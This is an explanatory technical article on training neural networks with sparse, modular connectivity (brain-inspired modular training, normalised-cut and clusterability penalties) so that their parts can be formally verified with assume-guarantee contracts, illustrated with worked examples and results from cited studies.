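# Training neural networks to have sparse, separable circuits that are easier to verify

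## Why proofs about a network need parts that can be separated

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Engineers choose the training procedure and the overall layout but not the rules that the finished network follows, and nobody can simply read those rules off the numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the name mechanistic interpretability for the attempt to recover them by studying a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Most of that work studies finished networks without changing how they are trained. A smaller line of research changes the training so that the network has few connections, or connections that fall into weakly linked groups. It has three main families: brain-inspired modular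 training, which penalises long connections; penalties that split a network into clusters; and weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the numbers are exactly zero.

Researchers build such networks both to make them readable and to prove things about them formally. A formal proof gives a guarantee for every input in a stated set, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

### A network as a graph

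A network is a graph, that is, a set of points with lines between them. The points are nodes, and each holds one number while the network runs, its activation. The lines are edges, and each carries a weight: one number, fixed by training, that scales whatever passes along the edge. A typical node, a neuron, multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its edge, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the total:

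a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. An edge with a weight of zero transmits nothing, so the graph can omit it. The number of nonzero weights is the network's L0. Almost all the weights in an ordinary, dense network are nonzero, whereas most of the weights in a weight-sparse model are exactly zero after training.

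The analyst chooses how much of the network counts as one node. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow a node to be anything from a neuron to a whole attention head. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI paper by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), uses a much finer division. Its nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and individual reads or writes of a residual channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

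### The parts of a transformer

Those terms describe the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Each place in the list is a residual channel, and the whole list is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this way of describing transformers standard. Every component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back, so the stream after any layer is the starting list plus the sum of all updates so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that components can communicate across layers and positions only through residual channels.

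Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get three short lists called the query, the key and the value. The entries of these lists are the attention channels. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the result by another weight matrix and adds it to the current position's stream.

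Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. In the notation of *Tracr* (2023), the layer computes σ(xW₁)W₂, where W₁ maps residual channels to neurons and W₂ maps the neurons' activations back to the residual channels. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" to the position that already holds "Bridge", and an MLP layer combines the two into a representation of the bridge.

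### What a formal verifier does

A formal verifier is a program that proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, or finds a counterexample. In Hadad and colleagues' definition, the verifier receives a network, a condition on the inputs, and a condition that describes unsafe outputs. The correct answer is "no" if some input meets the first condition and leads to an output that meets the second, and "yes" otherwise.

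For a network that classifies photographs of traffic lights, the input condition might admit every picture within a small distance of one photograph of a green light, and the unsafe output might be the label "red". A proof then rules out that error for the entire set, including pictures no camera has taken. Testing cannot do this because there are too many pictures to check. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, count 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

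A verifier avoids testing inputs one by one by reasoning about whole sets of them at once. If an input lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is −2, its contribution lies between −2 and 0, and the verifier can carry such ranges forward layer by layer. Exact answers are possible in principle for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. But exact verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, and all known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with network size. In practice, most verifiers compute bounds that contain all the true outputs but may be too loose to prove a true property.

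A proof also needs a formal statement of the property, which is hard to write. No one can write "shows a red light" as a formula over pixels, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for trained networks. They instead check a local property, asking the verifier to prove that every picture within a region of radius r around a labelled picture c gets the same label as c.

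### Contracts

Verification gets harder as networks grow, so it is natural to verify small pieces and combine the results. Suppose that module A passes a single number y to module B, which computes z = 2y + 1, and an engineer wants a guarantee that z never exceeds 3. B alone does not guarantee this, because y = 50 gives z = 101. But suppose the engineer can prove that A's output lies between 0 and 1 for every permitted input. A second proof, about B alone, shows that z is at most 3 whenever y lies in that range. Combined, the two proofs establish the limit on z for every permitted input to A, without anyone having to analyse the modules jointly. The proof about B does not depend on the size of A.

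A contract states that if a module's inputs meet an assumption, its outputs meet a guarantee. Here the range from 0 to 1 is A's guarantee and B's assumption. Computer scientists call this method assume-guarantee reasoning. Its simplest rule, used above, is that if A always satisfies R, and B satisfies P whenever R holds, then the combined system satisfies P.

Engineers already apply this to systems that contain neural networks. Păsăreanu and colleagues sketch an example in which a car must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One contract covers the brakes and the vehicle, and guarantees that the car stops in time if the incoming label is "red". The other requires the network to label pictures correctly inside the regions that a verifier has checked. The combined guarantee holds only in those regions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that triggers a fail-safe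 action for any picture outside them. The more recent *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses a specification of the network to link a neural-network verifier to a theorem prover, which checks mathematical arguments about the rest of the system.

Both designs make the cut at the network's outer edge, where engineers decided what passes across and what it means, as with "label equals red." Cutting inside a network requires a place where few values pass between the parts and those values have a meaning people can describe. Training does not normally produce either property.

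The number of values passed between parts matters because the values can depend on one another. Suppose A passes two numbers to B, y₁ = x and y₂ = 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, and B adds them. The sum is always 1, but if the contract states only that each number is between 0 and 1, B's proof can show only that the sum is at most 2. To prove that the sum is 1, the contract must also include the relation y₁ + y₂ = 1, and with hundreds of values there may be many such relations. Păsăreanu and colleagues call finding suitable assumptions a difficult and typically manual process, and *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) notes that the literature has much more on how to use contracts than on how to find them.

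### Why a dense model offers no such cut

In a dense transformer with 2,000 residual channels, every MLP neuron has an input weight from each channel and an output weight to each channel. If any ten MLP neurons are treated as a module, the assumption about the module's inputs has to cover 2,000 numbers, each a sum of contributions from every earlier head and neuron. The module's output is also added to all 2,000 channels.

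A proof has to account for even the small weights. If 2,000 channels can each take values up to 1 and each has a weight of 0.01, their joint contribution can reach 20. The channels may never all reach 1 together on real text, but a proof can rely on this only if somebody states it as an assumption and proves it.

The other obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing several. The term comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features f₁ and f₂ are each either 0 or 1, and the network stores both in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. Applying a ReLU to h recovers f₁, and applying a ReLU to −h recovers f₂, as long as at most one feature is present.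 When both are present, h is 0 and both look absent.

If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, the clash occurs on one input in ten thousand. That is a good tradeoff in training but not in a proof, because a single input on which both features occur is a counterexample to any contract that treats h = 0 as "neither". The contract then needs the added assumption that f₁ and f₂ never occur together, which depends on the part of the network that computes them, and the contract was meant to leave that part out.

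Researchers don't yet know how far superposition explains large models. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks and suggested that practical networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", but warned that it was unclear how much carries over. Gao and colleagues treat superposition as one hypothesised cause of unreadable neurons. Shi and colleagues show that neurons can also become unreadable without superposition. Rotating two cleanly stored features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, with no information lost.

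The design of a dense transformer gives no special role to individual residual channels, so one can rotate the whole residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing the model's behaviour. A contract such as "channel 7 stays between 0 and 1" may therefore hold in the original model and fail in the rotated one.

### Circuits, ablation and interfaces

A circuit is the subset of a network's nodes and edges said to carry out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. The smallest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges by Gao and colleagues' count.

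Researchers look for circuits by ablation, which means replacing a node's value with a constant and observing how the output changes. The constant may be zero or the node's average value. Critics call zero arbitrary because the node may never have had that value in training. Circuit pruning ablates nodes until only those needed for one task remain, while weight pruning deletes weights to make the whole network sparser, without targeting a particular task. An extracted circuit is faithful to the extent that it does what the full model does, for the same reasons.

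Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, report that there is no universally agreed definition of a module, though limited interaction with the rest is a recurring theme. For proofs, a module is a part of a network that can be described and checked separately from the rest, and its interface is all the values that pass between the two. A circuit may not be a module in this sense. Suppose a neuron in a circuit reads three channels, and the researchers found the circuit after freezing two of them at their averages. Those two channels vary in the working network, so the interface still has three incoming values, and a contract must account for each. A circuit with only a few nodes can therefore have a very wide interface.

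### Three properties that share a name

People use "sparse" for at least three different things, and a proof benefits from them to very different degrees.

Activation sparsity means that few internal values are nonzero on a given input. Different inputs can make different values nonzero, so every weight may matter for some input that a verifier has to cover. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. They produce activation sparsity but do not make the model's own weights sparser.

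A weight of zero is zero on every input, so a proof can drop that edge without having to bound any leftover contribution. Weight sparsity also tends to fix the choice of basis, since rotating the residual stream of a weight-sparse model would generally make its zero weights nonzero.

Interpretability researchers usually want a circuit with few interactions, in which most units have no direct influence on most others. Weight sparsity produces such circuits when the units are neurons and channels. Researchers can also pursue them in a dense model by learning new units, and Gao and colleagues cite work that trains sparse autoencoders so that each new unit depends on few earlier ones.

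A mixture-of-experts model is sparse in an everyday sense, because it sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of weights. Gao and colleagues note that it is still weight-dense, because almost all its weights are nonzero.

A network with sparse weights may still be hard to separate into parts. A ring of 1,000 nodes has two edges per node, and cutting two edges splits it in half. If the same nodes instead have four random edges each, the graph is still very sparse, but splitting it in half will almost certainly require cutting hundreds of edges. The two graphs differ in clusterability, the degree to which a network's weight lies inside groups of neurons rather than between them. Some training methods aim for few edges and others for separate groups, but in both cases the hope is that training can separate a network into parts whose properties can then be formally proved one part at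 a time.

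## Penalising long connections: brain-inspired modular training

Brain-inspired modular training takes its idea from biology. Longer nerve fibres take up more space, use more energy and delay signals more. Keeping cells that exchange many signals close together reduces all three, which may be one reason why brains are modular.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a related idea by simulated evolution. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes how small networks had to recognise objects on an eight-pixel artificial retina, where the left and right halves can be judged separately before the results are combined. Networks selected for performance alone had no modules. Adding selection against connections made the networks significantly more modular and better at adapting to new tasks. Mengistu, Huizinga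 and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found that the same pressure also produces modules nested inside modules.

These networks were tiny, and they were evolved rather than trained in the ordinary way. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) report in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* that Achterberg and colleagues (2023) penalised connection length in a trained recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, and saw clustering and energy efficiency on a one-step inference task. Achterberg and colleagues were interested in neuroscience, whereas Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, used the same kind of penalty to make networks readable and named the method brain-inspired modular training (BIMT).

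Brain-inspired modular training starts from a symmetry in ordinary networks. Exchanging two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, changes neither the output nor the usual penalties. Training therefore doesn't depend on a neuron's position, so it doesn't reward a network for keeping related neurons together.

### The penalty and the swaps

BIMT gives every neuron a place. Layers lie one above another, a distance y* apart, and the neurons of a layer sit at evenly spaced positions x between 0 and 1. A weight that joins a neuron at x to a neuron at x′ in the next layer has the length

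d = A|x − x′| + y*

where A sets how much sideways distance counts. Training then minimises

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y*|b|)

Here ℓ_pred is the ordinary prediction error, the first sum runs over all weights w, the second runs over the constants b that neurons add to their inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the values used in the formula experiments below, a connection with weight 0.5 between neurons at positions 0.2 and 0.7 has length 2 × |0.7 − 0.2| + 0.1 = 1.1 and a penalty of 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. If the two neurons were at the same position, the connection would have length 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05.

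The penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a strength of λd, however small the weight already is. A weight stays non-zero only if shrinking it slightly would raise the prediction error by more than it lowers the penalty. In the example, the long connection has to be eleven times as useful as the short one to stay non-zero.

Setting A to 0 gives the L1 penalty, a standard way to make networks sparse, which penalises weights by size regardless of connection length. The L1 penalty is the same for a ring of neurons as for a random graph with the same number of equally strong edges. A length penalty can be lower for the ring, because a ring can be laid out with only short edges, while a large random graph needs some long ones.

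Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts weights in small steps, and it can get stuck with long connections still in place. To move a useful neuron across its layer, it would have to dismantle the neuron in one place while building a copy in another. BIMT therefore adds a separate step that swaps neurons directly. Every 200 training steps it scores each neuron by adding up the absolute values of all its incoming and outgoing weights:

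s = Σ|w_in| + Σ|w_out|

The method selects the k neurons with the highest scores in each layer (k was 6 for the formulas and 30 in most other experiments). It swaps each one with whichever neuron in the same layer gives the largest drop in Σ d|w|, or leaves it in place if no swap reduces the sum.

Suppose that neuron P is at position 0.2 and neuron Q is at 0.7, and that both connect to a neuron at 0.7 in the next layer, P with a weight of 0.5 and Q with a weight of 0.1. The penalty on these two connections is 0.55 + 0.01 = 0.56. Swapping P and Q reduces it to 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16. Each neuron keeps its weights, so the swap doesn't change what the network computes.

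Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on a small regression problem. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without modules. Adding either the length penalty or neuron swaps helped, and using both gave a network that visibly splits into two parallel parts, with a lower test loss than L1 alone.

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) supports the view that a distance term has an effect on modularity that plain sparsity does not. In networks with a distance term, measured modularity kept rising as the penalty grew, while in networks without one it peaked and then fell.

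BIMT does not by itself produce weights of exactly zero. Liu and colleagues draw every weight in their network diagrams with a thickness proportional to its size, so the small ones are too thin to see, but a formal verifier still has to bound their combined effect. Pruning removes these weights, and on the regression problem the networks trained with the length penalty kept the lowest loss for a given number of remaining weights. Pruning changes the function slightly, so any proof has to be about the pruned network.

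### Results on small tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks, all small enough to run on a laptop processor within two hours. "Loss" is prediction error, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with independent parts | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared squares | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Nested formula | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
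| Two-moon classification | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Permutation group | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| In-context regression | loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for the classification tasks, though the fall in MNIST accuracy from 98.5% to 98.0% means a third more errors. On the four regression tasks, the loss rose by about 28%, by a factor of 2.5, and by factors of about 8 and 11, though the absolute errors stayed small.

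BIMT's effect is clearest on the formula tasks. One network had to compute y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, and BIMT split it into two parallel modules, one for each output. Another had to compute x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and training left it with a layer of only three active neurons, one for each square. A third learned the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and one of its layers passed everything through a single active neuron, whose value closely tracked the quantity under the root. That neuron is an ideal place to split a proof into two parts, because they would be connected by only one number with a known meaning.

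With so few weights left, Liu and colleagues could write down what the modules compute. One of them approximates x² on the range from −1 to 1 as

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), with σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The printed formula gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1. A contract guaranteeing that this module squares its input would be false, but one guaranteeing an output within 0.2 of x² would hold for that formula. Even the most legible module needs an error term in its guarantee, and the contract for the next module has to allow for that error.

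The method also worked on two-moon classification, in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points. The trained network had six useful hidden neurons, and deleting any one of its visible weights caused misclassifications. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, Liu and colleagues placed the neurons in three dimensions so that the image kept its shape. Training pruned the connections to edge pixels that are always blank.

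The permutation task shows that a visible structure can be misread. The network learned to combine the 24 ways of reordering four objects, and BIMT left nine active neurons in the layer that represents them. Each reordering can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries, and Liu and colleagues at first present the match as exact. But when they tested whether the nine neurons were a linear recoding of those matrices, the best fit from 100 different starting points left 56% of the representation's squared size unexplained. They conjecture that the network combines several representations into a sparser one, but what the neurons encode remains partly open.

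### Three modules that need each other

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers a and b and must return the remainder of a + b after division by 59. For example, 40 and 30 give 11. Liu and colleagues represented each number by 32 trainable values, fed both lists to a network with two hidden layers, trained it on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The trained network looked like a tree with three roots. In two modules the 59 numbers formed circles, which suit arithmetic that wraps around, and in the third they formed a bow-tie shape in three dimensions.

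Liu and colleagues then removed one module at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module. Guessing would score about 1.7%.

The paper compares the mechanism to majority voting for error correction, and reports that networks trained from other random starting points usually had an odd number of modules, which fits that comparison. But if each of three modules could find the right answer alone, removing one would leave two that agree, and accuracy would barely change. The large drops in accuracy when a module is removed suggest that each module supplies part of the evidence and that only their combined evidence identifies the answer.

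A simplified example with two modules shows how this affects a proof. Suppose the correct answer is 11 and the main alternatives are 12 and 40. Module A gives 11, 12 and 40 scores of 5, 5 and 1, and module B gives them 5, 1 and 5. The totals are 10, 6 and 6, so the network answers correctly, but without module B, 11 and 12 would tie.

Neither A nor B satisfies the contract "returns the right answer". We can prove only that A scores the right answer at least as high as the answer 12 and at least 4 points higher than the answer 40. B has the same guarantee with 12 and 40 swapped, and adding the two shows that the right answer wins by at least 4 points. A proof by parts is therefore still possible, provided that the modules interact only where their scores are added. But each contract has to state a margin against all 58 wrong answers for every pair of inputs, and none of those statements describes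 a task a person would recognise.

A computer can try all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs to this network, so a proof by parts is unnecessary, but the network is useful as a warning about larger models. Weak connections between modules make it possible to describe each module separately, but they do not make the modules' jobs separate. In the formula task with independent outputs, the modules had separate jobs because the task itself consisted of separate parts.

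The modules also vary from one training run to the next. When Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 to the starting weights, the trained network was quite different between its second layer and its output, though the modules stayed mostly in the same places. Contracts written for one trained network might therefore need rewriting after retraining, even with the same data and settings.

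### Circuit discovery on MNIST

Liu and colleagues judged their networks largely by eye, although the published version of their paper adds a numerical measure of modularity, on which BIMT scored highest. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) asked whether BIMT also helps software that searches for circuits automatically.

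Nainani trained an MLP on MNIST under five regimes: no penalty, L1 alone, L1 with the length penalty, L1 with the swaps, and full BIMT. Nainani then looked for circuits that detect closed circles or straight lines. To find the circle circuits, Nainani ran the network on an 8 and on a 3, which differ mainly in whether the loops close, then copied the activation of one neuron at a time from the 8 run into the 3 run and measured how far the output moved towards that of the 8. The neurons with the strongest effect in each layer formed the circuit. The logit difference is the gap between the raw output scores of the circuit and those of the whole network, so lower values mean a closer match. Sparsity runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean fewer connections.

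| Training regime | Circles: logit difference | Circles: sparsity | Lines: logit difference | Lines: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 0.864 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |
| L1 alone | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 0.955 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.956 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 0.963 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.958 |
| L1 and length charge | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 0.982 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.981 |
| Full BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 0.986 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.984 |

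The results only partly support Nainani's conclusion that BIMT outperforms the other regimes in every case. Most of the improvement over the unpenalised network comes from L1 alone. Full BIMT clearly improves on L1 for circles, but for lines the difference between them is much smaller than the error bars. The length penalty does reliably make the circuits sparser, leaving about a third as many connections as L1. Some of the gap with the unpenalised network may also come from scale, since shrinking a network's weights can shrink its output scores and the differences between them.

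The search itself sped up by less than 3%, taking 93.8 seconds instead of 95.4 for circles and 84.5 instead of 86.5 for lines. Training with swaps needed almost 1.5 times the memory and considerably more time.

The error bars come from resampling test images 50 times, with one trained network for each regime. They don't measure how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained, and the modular addition experiments suggest that this variation could be large. Nainani acknowledges that the evidence covers only one dataset and one type of network, and worries that forcing a network to use fewer connections might increase superposition, which would make the circuit smaller but harder to read.

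### Modules that steer

Soligo and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their agents moved through small grid worlds. In one, they had to reach the correct one of two keys, and in the others, which were two- or three-dimensional, they had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The network that chose each move had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

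They changed the penalty to log((d − d_s)|w| + 1), where d_s adjusts how much length matters relative to size. L1 penalises two weights of 1 as much as one weight of 2. With the logarithm, and ignoring length, the penalty is 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39 for the two small weights and log 3 ≈ 1.10 for the single large one, which pushes training towards fewer connections. After the main training run they deleted every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, then trained the network further without the penalty. This makes the deleted weights exactly zero, which BIMT as Liu and colleagues describe it does not do.

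As the penalty grew, the networks split into one module for moving left and right and another for moving up and down. To test this, Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its weights to −50. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. With a module disabled, agents in the obstacle worlds succeeded less often, but the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise. The remaining modules still did their own job, unlike those in the networks trained on modular addition.

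At the penalty strength where modules emerged, the success rate fell by 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle world, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key world. Training took 17% longer on average, mostly because of the penalty rather than the swaps, whereas Nainani found the reverse. The resulting networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters.

The obstacle worlds may lose more because avoiding an obstacle requires knowing both its horizontal and vertical position. An obstacle one step to the right of the agent blocks a move to the right, while one that is one step right and two steps up does not. A module that reads only horizontal positions receives the same input in both cases, so it must either avoid both or sometimes collide. Soligo and colleagues report that under strong penalties, where the modules in these worlds became fully independent, the networks relied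 more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions. If this explanation is right, the penalty made the modules easy to separate partly by discarding information needed to guarantee safety.

Sparse networks did help the researchers find a flaw in their agent for the video game Pong. The agent kept strong connections to the input for the opponent's position, because in training the opponent followed the ball. It would fail against an opponent that played differently. Retraining without that input reduced performance only slightly.

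Soligo and colleagues also suggest that independent modules could be formally verified in isolation, which would reduce the complexity of the proof, but they did not try this.

### Language models

Liu and colleagues ended by asking whether BIMT would work for large language models, perhaps as a way to fine-tune existing ones. As of October 2026 there seems to be no published test of a length penalty on a transformer trained on text. In the closest experiment, their own two-layer transformer learned in-context regression, which meant predicting wx for a new number x from one example pair, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁. It did this with few visible connections, but no single neuron held w, and pairs of neurons encoded it in nonlinear ways.

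Several recent projects give language models some spatial or modular structure by other means. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, trained models including GPT-Neo-125M so that nearby units have similar functions, as nearby cells in the brain do. *Topoformer* (2025) used local connectivity to seek a similar arrangement in a BERT model. Neither was meant to divide a network into parts. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided a pretrained model's layers into four expert modules.

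*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) works on much larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, without giving neurons positions. It compares how different kinds of training text would change each attention head or block of neurons. If the changes point in the same direction, the head or block goes mainly to a shared module, and if one kind of text dominates, it goes mainly to a specialised one. Each can belong partly to several modules, and the model stays dense.

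In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) instead retrains trained models of up to 4 billion parameters so that one chosen behaviour uses fewer connections between heads and MLP layers. The resulting circuits were smaller than those found by the best search on unchanged models in 30 of 32 comparisons, by a factor of 8.1 on average. But the connections outside the circuit remain active when the model runs, so a smaller circuit does not reduce the interface a proof has to cover.

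Applying BIMT to a large transformer is difficult for reasons that Liu and colleagues already met with a two-layer one. They removed layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use, because it works against sparsity, and they left a principled solution to future work. The residual stream also limits how neurons can be rearranged. In an MLP, each layer's neurons can be reordered independently, but a transformer's layers share their residual channels, so one ordering of the channels has to serve all of them. Neurons inside an attention head can be swapped only with others in that head. An arrangement that shortens the wiring in one layer can lengthen it in another, and a model with dozens of layers has many more such conflicts than a model with two.

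## Penalties that split a network into weakly connected clusters

Brain-inspired modular training produces groups of neurons indirectly, by penalising long connections. Other methods reward separation directly, without using distances between neurons. They need a measure of how well a network divides into groups, such as the normalised cut from graph theory.

### The normalised cut

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), researchers treat a multi-layer perceptron as a graph in which the strength of each edge is the absolute value of its weight. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group of neurons is the sum of their degrees. For a division of the network into groups X₁ to Xₖ, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

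n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

where cut(X) is the total strength of the edges that join X to the rest of the network and vol(X) is its volume. Each fraction is the share of a group's volume that leads outside it. With four groups the n-cut lies between 0 and 4, and a quarter of it is the average share.

A layer with four inputs and four outputs can be split into two groups of two inputs and two outputs each. If weights inside a group are 1 and weights between groups are 0.5, every neuron has a degree of 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, so each group of four neurons has a volume of 12. Eight edges of weight 0.5 connect the two groups. Their total weight is 4, a third of each group's volume. The n-cut adds this fraction for both groups, giving 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

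Dividing by the volume stops the measure from favouring trivial divisions. Cutting off a single weakly connected neuron removes very little connection strength, but all of that neuron's connections lead outside its group, so its fraction is 1.

Trying every possible division would take far too long even for a small network, so the researchers use spectral clustering. The algorithm builds a matrix called the normalised Laplacian from the edge strengths and takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector holds one number per neuron, which gives every neuron k coordinates. If the network consisted of k groups with no edges between them, all the neurons in a group would have the same coordinates. When the edges between groups are weak, neurons in the same group have similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm can sort them into clusters. Spectral clustering usually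 finds a good division but not always the best one, so the measured n-cut may overstate how entangled the network is.

### How modular ordinary networks are

The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They pruned 90% of the weights as training continued, then measured the n-cut with four clusters. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of each network 320 times. Shuffling preserves the number and sizes of the nonzero weights, so a lower n-cut in the trained network must come from how its weights are arranged. They trained some networks with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training.

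| Dataset | Dropout | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 | 97.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 | 89.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 | 41.5% |
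| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 | 42.2% |

Most of the trained networks were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, but five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. Dropout made networks more clusterable on every dataset, which surprised the researchers because it should encourage a neuron to spread its weight over many others.

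The differences are statistically clear but small. An n-cut of 2.00 means that, on average, half of a cluster's volume leads outside it. The share is 51% for the shuffled MNIST networks, and even the best result in the table, 1.73, corresponds to 43%. Networks with random starting weights score between 2.3 and 2.45, or roughly 58% to 61%, so most of the improvement comes from having fewer weights and less from how training arranged them. The researchers call the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

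They also tested whether training makes networks modular regardless of the data. Networks trained on images of random noise with random labels could not learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. But with only 3,000 noise images and longer training, the networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, 1.88 on average against 2.01. Before pruning, the same networks had an average n-cut of 2.46, no better than random starting weights. Networks seem to need to learn something to become more modular than their shuffles, and pruning makes that extra modularity visible.

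Later work by the same group added training methods that promote clusterability, which made multi-layer perceptrons more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

### The clusterability loss

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, built a measure of separation into the training objective of several kinds of network. Their measure applies to one weight matrix at a time. Each cluster contains some of the matrix's input neurons and some of its output neurons, and clusterability is the share of the squared weight that stays inside clusters:

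C = (sum of w² over weights inside clusters) / (sum of w² over all weights)

In the layer with four inputs and four outputs, the eight weights within clusters contribute 8 × 1² = 8 and the eight weights between clusters contribute 8 × 0.5² = 2, so C = 8/10 = 0.8. For a random division into k equal clusters, C is about 1/k. When Golechha and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters, C was about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

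Training then minimises

ℓ = ℓ_pred − λC

where ℓ_pred is again the prediction error and C is added up over all the matrices to be split. Golechha and colleagues used λ = 40, found the results stable for other values, and chose four clusters, which they describe as arbitrary. Computing C takes time proportional to the number of weights in the matrix, and the method needs no neuron swaps.

Golechha and colleagues fix the clusters before training, as four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. The neurons in an untrained layer are interchangeable, so one equal division is as good as another. The researchers also tried starting from clusters found by a spectral algorithm, but the small advantage disappeared during training. In an already trained language model, the neurons have roles, and an arbitrary division may separate neurons that work together.

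Unlike the penalties used in brain-inspired modular training, the loss pulls less on smaller weights. Differentiating C shows that the pull on a weight between clusters is proportional to the weight, so within one matrix a weight of 0.01 is pulled towards zero a tenth as strongly as a weight of 0.1. The loss makes the weights between clusters small but does little to bring them all the way to zero. It also doesn't encourage sparsity inside a cluster, because larger weights there increase C. A matrix can have a clusterability of 1 while every neuron connects to every other neuron in its cluster.

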